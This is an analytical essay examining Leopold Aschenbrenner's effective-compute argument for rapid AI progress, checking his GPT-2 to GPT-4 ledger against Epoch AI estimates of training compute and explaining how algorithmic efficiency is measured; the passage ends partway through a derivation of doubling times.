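# Effective compute and the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump as an argument for further rapid AI progress

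## The argument and the terms it uses

Effective compute measures what goes into training an AI model by multiplying the amount of calculation in the training run by the efficiency of the methods used. A method that needs half the calculation for the same result therefore counts the same as doubling the hardware. This lets researchers compare models built years apart with different techniques. Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known forecast in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) relies mainly on this measure. He argued that the effective compute behind OpenAI's language models grew roughly 100,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another rise of that size by the end of 2027, and thought it should improve the models about as much as the first had. In his view, that could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system able to do all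 the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By September 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of his talk at Stanford, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). His financial interest in the forecast doesn't count against the argument, but it is a reason to check the numbers. Most of them are easy to check, because he attributes the essay to public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", not to anything he saw inside OpenAI.

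### The three models

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening, the model could continue for a page in fluent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and mentioned failures such as fires that burn under water. GPT-2 did badly on more exact tasks. To make it summarize news articles, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, put "TL;DR:" after each article and kept the first three sentences the model produced. They scored the results by ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for the article's first three.

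In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. They gave it new tasks purely in words, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic, use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing one definition, and write short news articles that human judges had trouble telling from real ones. It still struggled with some reading-comprehension tests and with judging whether one statement follows from another.

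The most quoted example of GPT-4's performance in 2023 is the American bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it 298 points out of 400 on a simulated exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, compared with 213 points and around the 10th percentile for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The 90th percentile figure is open to question. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a re-analysis by Martínez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers, the 45th among qualified attorneys, and only the 15th among attorneys on the written parts. GPT-4 also did poorly on some other tests, such as the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, where it scored 30 out of 150, slightly below GPT-3.5. The improvement over GPT-2 was still large, since GPT-2 could barely beat random sentences at summarising and GPT-4 could pass a professional exam.

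### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training runs the model on a large body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This first and usually largest stage of training is called pre-training.

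Loss is the average error in those predictions. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

where Σ adds up the terms for all N tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss on that token of log 10, about 2.3 with natural logarithms. At one in five the loss is 1.6. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

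Radford and colleagues trained the same model at four sizes, and perplexity fell with each increase in size. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, it went from 65.9 at 117 million parameters to 47.3, then 40.3, then 35.8 at 1.5 billion. Loss per word fell steadily, from about 4.2 to about 3.6, but this took thirteen times as many parameters. By 2020, Brown and colleagues had enough evidence of this kind to expect gains from a much bigger model. They cited findings that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and that lower loss goes with better performance on many practical tasks. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

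Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For every token it processes, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This total is the model's physical compute, the number of operations that chips actually carried out.

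Numbers this size are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 100x is 2 OOMs, 100,000x is 5 OOMs, and 3x is about half an OOM. Multiplying factors is the same as adding their OOMs.

Now suppose somebody finds a way to train a model to GPT-3's level with a tenth of the compute. Aschenbrenner counts that as one OOM, exactly as if the builders had bought ten times the hardware and kept the old method. In general,

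effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gained since a reference date

and so the OOMs of effective compute are the OOMs of hardware plus the OOMs of better methods. A thousand times the physical compute, used a hundred times as efficiently, makes 100,000 times the effective compute, or 3 + 2 = 5 OOMs.

Some improvements don't fit this scheme well. A model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to use, and Aschenbrenner thinks it has abilities that its users can't reach. Training it on human ratings of its answers brings out some of these abilities, as does letting it reason step by step before it answers or giving it tools such as a web browser. He calls these changes "unhobbling". They can greatly change what a model can be used for while adding little to the cost of training it.

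### The premises

With these terms the argument is short. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute grew by 4.5–6 OOMs, and unhobbling turned a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot.
2. Models get reliably better with each OOM of effective compute.
3. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, effective compute will grow by another 3–6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, and more unhobbling will turn chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.
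4. Therefore a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 should follow by the end of 2027, plausibly to models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

The argument depends heavily on premise 2, but Aschenbrenner defends it mainly in two footnotes. In one, he combines the original scaling-law results with later estimates of compute and efficiency, and finds a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs. In the other, he responds to the worry that scale improves only the loss and not anything people care about. He cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems, measured by the average logarithm of the pass rate, followed a predictable line across 6 OOMs of compute. He writes that it is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". I think this is good evidence that progress is predictable on some scale, but weaker evidence about how much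 the next OOM is worth in useful work, since the measure that produces a straight line may not be the one that matters to an employer. He partly acknowledges this when he describes the extrapolation as rough and qualitative.

The conclusion also claims that a jump of the same size is coming, and that such a jump from GPT-4 would reach the level of an AI researcher. He bases the second claim on an analogy with schooling, in which GPT-2 is a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and he grants that the analogy is highly imperfect.

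The essay's wording gets stronger as it goes on. At the start, AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", and by the end the world is "on course" for it. The premises support the first claim much better than the second.

### The ledger

The figures behind premises 1 and 3 form a small ledger.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
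| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs (best guess about 2) |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs (best guess about 5) |
| Unhobbling (outside the total) | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The last row often causes confusion. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a reader's digest of the essay, includes unhobbling in effective compute. That reading is understandable, because Aschenbrenner says in the essay that he will trace all three kinds of progress in the same units. But he then finds unhobbling hard to put on that scale, guesses that it matters about as much as the other two, and leaves it out of the totals.

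Aschenbrenner takes his estimates of past physical compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, lists about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these figures, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, an increase of 3.3–4 OOMs. He writes 3,000 to 10,000. The 3,000 seems to come from adding up rounded steps (about 2 OOMs to GPT-3, then 1.5–2 to GPT-4), and the difference matters little given the fivefold uncertainty about GPT-4's compute.

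The estimate for past algorithmic progress is less certain. Aschenbrenner starts from a long-run trend of about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or 2 OOMs over four years. He then lowers the estimate because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and GPT-4 had finished pre-training in 2022, so the jump may reflect only two years of new methods. That gives a cautious lower bound of 1 OOM.

He also checks his estimate against prices. At its release, GPT-4 cost users about as much per token as GPT-3 had. The price of running a model depends roughly on its parameter count, and the standard recipe splits extra training compute evenly, in OOMs, between more parameters and more data. If the price did not rise, better algorithms must have offset the half of the increase that would have gone into parameters. On that reasoning, algorithms supplied half the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.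 Physical compute rose by 1.5–2 OOMs, so algorithms would have added another 1.5–2, which is in the upper part of his range. He calls the calculation very naive, which is fair, because a company can set a price for many reasons.

He thinks 2 more OOMs of physical compute are very likely by the end of 2027, which would mean a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms, he extends the trend to get about 2 OOMs, though the gain could be smaller if good ideas run out, or larger if there is a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the network design that all the GPT models use.

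The ranges in both columns add up: 3.5–4 plus 1–2 OOMs is 4.5–6, and 2–3 plus 1–3 is 3–6. Whether Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, or 100,000x, matches his trends depends on the length of the forecast period. The trends, 0.5 OOM a year from hardware and 0.5 from algorithms, come to 1 OOM a year. Over the "four years" in which he usually states the forecast, that makes 4 OOMs, or 10,000x, a tenth of his best guess. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly 4.8 years before the end of 2027. Over that period the trends give 4.8 OOMs, about 63,000x, which rounds to his 5.

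Another way to reach 5 OOMs depends on a less certain assumption. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, and the hardware growth he calls very likely adds another 2. The total of 4 is half an OOM below even the low estimate for the past jump. To reach 5, he needs the $100 billion cluster, which he calls only plausible.

His most striking illustration depends on the same choice. He writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 will be able to train an equivalent model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so 5 OOMs would reduce the time to a little over one minute (ignoring, as he does, the practical limits on splitting a training run across so many chips). With 4 OOMs, training would take thirteen minutes, and with 3 OOMs, more than two hours.

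The two columns also differ in where the growth comes from. At the midpoints of his ranges, physical compute supplied 3.75 of the 5.25 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about 70 per cent. At his trend rates, it supplies half of the next jump. The share falls partly because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was unusually quick. The hardware already existed, and OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a data centre, which builders can't repeat. The forecast therefore depends much more on algorithms than the earlier growth did, and algorithmic progress is the hardest part for outsiders to measure because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods.

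### What Aschenbrenner concedes

He says plainly that the error bars are large. At the low end of his range, effective compute grows by a total of 3 OOMs by 2027, which is less than physical compute alone contributed to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess implies another jump of that size, but much of the rest of his range implies a smaller one.

Data is the obstacle that worries him most. Bigger models need more text, and the supply of good text on the internet is running out. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates cuts that to about 30 trillion, and a lot of what remains is junk. Repeating the same text helps for a while, though he cites research in which the benefit had all but vanished after sixteen passes. He accepts that without something new, progress would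 level off however much money the companies spent, and he sees "a very real chance" of that.

He thinks the laboratories will probably find a way round this. A student learns from a hard textbook by arguing with it and trying the exercises, while a language model skims it once, so models ought to be able to learn more from less data. He also points to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved beyond them by playing against itself. He may well be right, but this part of his argument depends on researchers inventing something, while the rest of the essay extends a line on a graph. The past trend in algorithmic efficiency is weak evidence about whether researchers will succeed.

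He adds that unhobbling might also fall short, leaving the world with expert chatbots rather than expert colleagues, or that the trends might break. A simple way of letting models think for longer, on the other hand, could bring AGI sooner than he expects. He also thinks growth in effective compute must slow sharply after this decade, so if the growth before then doesn't produce AGI, it could take a long time to arrive.

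For the forecast to go through as he states it, all of the following have to be true, or near enough:

- The public estimates of physical compute are roughly right, and it goes on growing by about 0.5 OOM a year.
- Algorithmic efficiency really does improve by about 0.5 OOM a year in the largest models, and not only in the smaller ones that outsiders can study.
- A gain from better methods is interchangeable with a gain from more hardware, so that multiplying the two gives a meaningful number.
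- Unhobbling adds something beyond what the algorithmic trend already includes, and there is plenty of it left.
- More effective compute improves the abilities that research and engineering work require, as well as the loss.
- Five OOMs on top of GPT-4 buy as large an improvement as five OOMs on top of GPT-2 did.
- Money, chips, electricity and data hold out until the end of 2027.

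## How much physical compute has grown

Physical compute should be the easiest part of Aschenbrenner's estimate to check, because it is a count of operations. OpenAI published enough about GPT-2 and GPT-3 for outsiders to calculate that count, but then stopped releasing such details. For GPT-4 and most leading models since, researchers have had to estimate it from leaks, chip counts and test scores.

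### How researchers estimate a training run

When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, researchers can calculate the number of operations directly. For GPT-3, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gave about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³. Two of the six FLOP are used to predict the token and four to learn from it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that learning takes twice as many operations because the training program must calculate, for each layer, how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of those calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction. Some newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so researchers count only those.

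If the developer keeps the size and the data secret, the hardware offers another route:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI cites 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for LaMDA, a Google language model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database guide, gives 30–50 per cent as typical for large runs.

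GPT-4 makes a good example. The AI news site Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training) for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a utilisation of one third,

25,000 × (3.1 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

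which matches the figure that Epoch AI gives. Other choices within the plausible ranges for time and utilisation produce anything from 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵. So if the leak is accurate, the estimate is good to within a factor of two. If it isn't, the arithmetic can't rescue it.

For some models, even the hardware is unknown, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve to their scores on each benchmark, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A more serious problem is that the estimates depend on the assumption that better scores come from more compute, so they can't also be evidence for it. Epoch AI says that studies of the relationship between compute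 and scores should exclude these estimates, which include its figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the most important models of 2024.

Epoch AI sorts its database entries into three grades, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the lowest grade, "speculative", because the estimate relies on secondhand reporting. Taken literally, a 31x interval runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any model in the database. The true uncertainty about GPT-4's compute is probably much smaller, because the grade reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and data is least certain. Still, an error of half an OOM in the compute estimate for a closed model would not be unusual.

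### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Of the three estimates that Aschenbrenner took from Epoch, only the one for GPT-2 has changed much.

| Model | Release | Estimate in the essay (FLOP) | Epoch AI's later estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Compute estimates for a model this old can easily be off by a factor of two. By the six-FLOP rule, 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP implies that GPT-2 processed about 210 billion tokens, or roughly twenty passes through its 40 gigabytes of text at an average of four characters per token. The older estimate implies more than forty passes. Different assumptions about how long OpenAI trained the model would be enough to explain the difference.

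With the later figures, GPT-4 used about 11,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, or 4.0 OOMs. That is slightly above the range of 3,000 to 10,000 times in Situational Awareness. The revision supports the claim that the past jump was huge, but it also means that compute would have to grow more for the next jump to match it.

Epoch AI has revised some of its other compute estimates far more than those for the GPT models. In an earlier analysis, it put DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP, but its later table lists both below 10²¹, a cut of more than a hundredfold.

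Compute grew by four OOMs in the 4.1 years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about 1 OOM a year. The low end of the essay's estimates gives about 0.8 OOMs a year. Both rates are well above the 0.5 OOMs a year that Aschenbrenner gives as the long-run trend and uses for his forecast. Growth was much faster before GPT-3 than after it. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute rose by 2.2 OOMs in fifteen months, a rate of 1.7 OOMs a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it rose by 1.8 OOMs in 2.8 years, a rate of 0.65 OOMs a year, or a factor of 4.5 each year.

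The slower rate is the normal one. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was growing 4–5x a year (0.6–0.7 OOM) for notable models overall, for the very largest models, and for OpenAI's models. It also checked how well this trend would have predicted GPT-4. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute falls between the two.

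Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM a year (about 3.2x) is therefore a cautious estimate of the trend. Over the 4.8 years from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, it gives 2.4 OOMs, while Epoch's range gives 2.9 to 3.4. His upper figure of 3 OOMs, which he calls only plausible, is roughly what would result if the largest training runs kept growing at their pace up to 2024.

### The overhang

GPT-3's training compute was so far above GPT-2's because GPT-2 was small even for its time. Google's translation system GNMT had used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2016, more than three times as much as GPT-2, according to Epoch AI. In December 2019, ten months after GPT-2, OpenAI published a paper on OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Training OpenAI Five took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, 35 times as much as GPT-2. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in autumn 2019. The chips, money and skill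 to train a much bigger language model already existed, but OpenAI hadn't yet used them for language. Aschenbrenner describes this as an overhang of compute.

Starting the count at OpenAI Five instead of GPT-2 gives a rough estimate of the overhang. GPT-3 used less than five times as much compute as OpenAI Five, and GPT-4 used about 310 times as much, or 2.5 OOMs more. The remaining 1.5 of the 4 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from bringing language models up to a scale that OpenAI had already reached in games. Ordinary growth over those ten months would account for about 0.5 OOMs, leaving an overhang of about 1 OOM.

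The same pattern shows up across the field. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew by 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, about twice as fast as for AI models in general. Among the ten largest language models at each date, it found that growth slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Its explanation is that language models started small and, after catching up with the largest AI systems of any kind, could grow only as fast as the frontier did. The date of the slowdown is uncertain (the 90 per cent interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021), but the explanation fits the individual models well.

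That overhang can't recur, because language models are now the largest systems anyone trains. But training compute could still jump suddenly if a company used its largest data centre to train a single model for three months. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest data centre could complete in a month. At twenty a month, three months of training would use as much compute as sixty GPT-4s, which is 1.8 OOMs above GPT-4 and more than any known training run has used.

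Doing so would take chips away from other work. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000. He said tying up about half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needs them to serve its users and run experiments. In 2020 OpenAI could scale up a cheap experiment without giving up much else, but a similar leap today would compete with its main business for chips.

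### The record after GPT-4

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for some of the main models since GPT-4.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 |
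| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large training runs, put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on how long xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips had spent on training. The later figure is a quarter lower. The figure for GPT-4.5 is less certain. A separate list from Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a third of the figure above and would put the model just 0.5 OOM above GPT-4.

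For about two years after GPT-4, the largest training runs hardly grew. Growth resumed in February 2025 with two models released within ten days of each other, and Grok 4 used slightly more compute that July. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest run rose by 1.4 OOMs in 2.3 years, or 0.6 OOM a year. That is slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed and near the bottom of Epoch's range.

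The biggest models were often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's comments suggest cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Aschenbrenner's trend line for physical compute roughly held over this period, but much of the progress users noticed came from models well below it.

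Many of these models were also smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the trend up to GPT-4 had continued, he would have expected models with nearly 10 trillion parameters by late 2024. He inferred his estimates from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million, and it would be hard to serve a model of GPT-4's size that fast at that price. He thinks his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

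Erdil's main explanation is demand. After ChatGPT became popular, the cost of answering users began to rival the cost of training. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers had reason to train them on more text than would be ideal if only training costs mattered. Developers also used large models to teach small ones (distillation), and DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research of 2022 had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Training compute can still rise when models shrink, because the six-FLOP rule multiplies parameters by tokens. Meta kept its Llama model at 70 billion parameters from version 2 to version 3 but used far more text, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute rose about tenfold.

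### GPT-5 and GPT-6

Training compute rose by around 100x with each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out only six months before. This is an outside judgement made without knowing the actual figure for either model, and Epoch gives no estimate for GPT-5.

Its explanation starts with post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves and reasons. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training unusually worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training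 and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million.

That explains how OpenAI could train a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to its largest model. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training takes a lot of trial and error, each trial costs more on a bigger model, and someone has to prepare suitable problems and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. So, on Epoch's account, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. This explanation is plausible, but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

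The growth of reasoning training resembles the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Like language modelling in 2019, reasoning training in 2024 was a small experiment next to a large stock of chips, so developers could scale it up very fast. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they were multiplying this compute by ten every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at one per cent of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months. After that, tripling the reasoning training roughly doubles the compute for the entire run, so growth has to slow to the pace at which companies can add chips. Something like an overhang therefore did recur in the short term, in a different stage of training, but it too could happen only once.

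Epoch therefore expected the pause in the growth of total compute to be temporary. It forecast that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good text or practice problems got in the way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also presents the case for a temporary pause, because data centres take time to build and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

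OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which links to data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

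The hardware formula gives some idea of the scale. A Blackwell GPU does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. For 100,000 of them at 30–50 per cent utilisation,

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × (0.3 to 0.5) × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The ninety-day training run is an assumption based on GPT-4, and a run twice as long would double the result. Even at 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster would exceed the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in about a month, so Epoch's forecast for GPT-6 was very probably right.

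On this rough estimate, Astra is 1.4–1.7 OOMs above GPT-4. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year from March 2023 would have reached 1.7 by then, and Epoch's 5x a year would have reached 2.4. Physical compute has apparently kept close to Aschenbrenner's cautious trend, but only if the true figure is nearer the top of this range. It has probably fallen behind the faster growth of the decade before. A larger, undisclosed run could change both conclusions.

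### What the final run leaves out

All these figures cover only the run that produced the finished model. That was a fair summary of what went into training a model in the GPT-3 era, but it is less so now, partly because OpenAI spends so much on experiments. Using press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and GPT-4.5 at slightly less. By these estimates, GPT-4.5's final run cost less than a tenth of one year's research compute. GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller.

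Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, makes training compute harder to count. The six-FLOP rule covers only the tokens that a model learns from, but the model also has to write the attempts, at two FLOP per parameter per token. If it writes ten solutions of equal length and learns from one, then for each token of that solution it spends twenty FLOP per parameter on writing and six on learning, so the rule would miss more than three-quarters of the work. In the known cases so far, the extra training has taken a smaller share. Epoch AI lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, at 4.0 × 10²⁴, so the extra training made up about 15 per cent of R1's total. R1 dates from January 2025, early in the rise of these methods.

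There is no agreed way to count training compute when a small model learns from synthetic data generated by a large one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large model. Leaving it out makes the small model seem remarkably efficient, but including it counts the same operations five times if the large model generated training text for five models. Erdil points out that generating text is also a way to use more compute for training without making the model or its dataset bigger.

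The experiments matter most for Aschenbrenner's argument. They don't train the released model, so they add nothing to its physical compute. The better methods they produce are already counted under algorithmic efficiency, so adding the compute used for experiments to physical compute would count their contribution twice.

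## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Researchers have to infer how much a laboratory's methods have improved by comparing models, because chip counts and leaked training schedules don't measure it. They call the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result the method's compute-equivalent gain. The estimate depends on which result they hold fixed and which models they compare.

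### From AlexNet to a fitted curve

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in 2020. They rebuilt popular image classifiers released after AlexNet, the best of 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. That is 1.64 OOMs in seven years, or about 0.23 a year.

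The result is easy to interpret, but it covers one task at one level of performance. The same two researchers found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 design on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute, a gain of 0.6 OOM a year, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

Even within ImageNet, estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress can differ by about a factor of ten depending on the performance target, according to Epoch AI. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to add little. The same design might need a vast amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

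In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a single formula to the results of many ImageNet models and calculated the rate of progress from its parameters, so they didn't have to choose a performance target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method in effect averages over many targets, but needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months. Epoch AI puts this at 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.78. Hernandez and Brown's rate falls just below that range, although both studies used ImageNet.

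### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 themselves. About 231 had the data they needed: perplexity on a standard text (WikiText or Penn Treebank), publication date, number of parameters and training set size. These models date from 2012 to 2023. The main analysis used at most three from any one paper, because including several similar models could make the estimates look more certain than they are.

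The starting point is the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla research:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

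Nothing in this formula depends on when somebody built the model. To bring in better methods, Ho and colleagues assume that parameters and text both become more useful at a steady rate. They define effective parameters and effective data as

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law in place of N and D gives

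L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

with a = α × α′ and b = β × β′. Each passing year therefore shrinks both kinds of error by a fixed percentage, even if N and D stay the same. The regression compares models of different sizes and dates to find a and b.

The doubling times follow directly. Effective data doubles when e^(β′T) = 2, so

T_D = (β/b) × ln 2

and for effective parameters T_N = (α/a) × ln 2. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the other two, and its doubling time T_C satisfies

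1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

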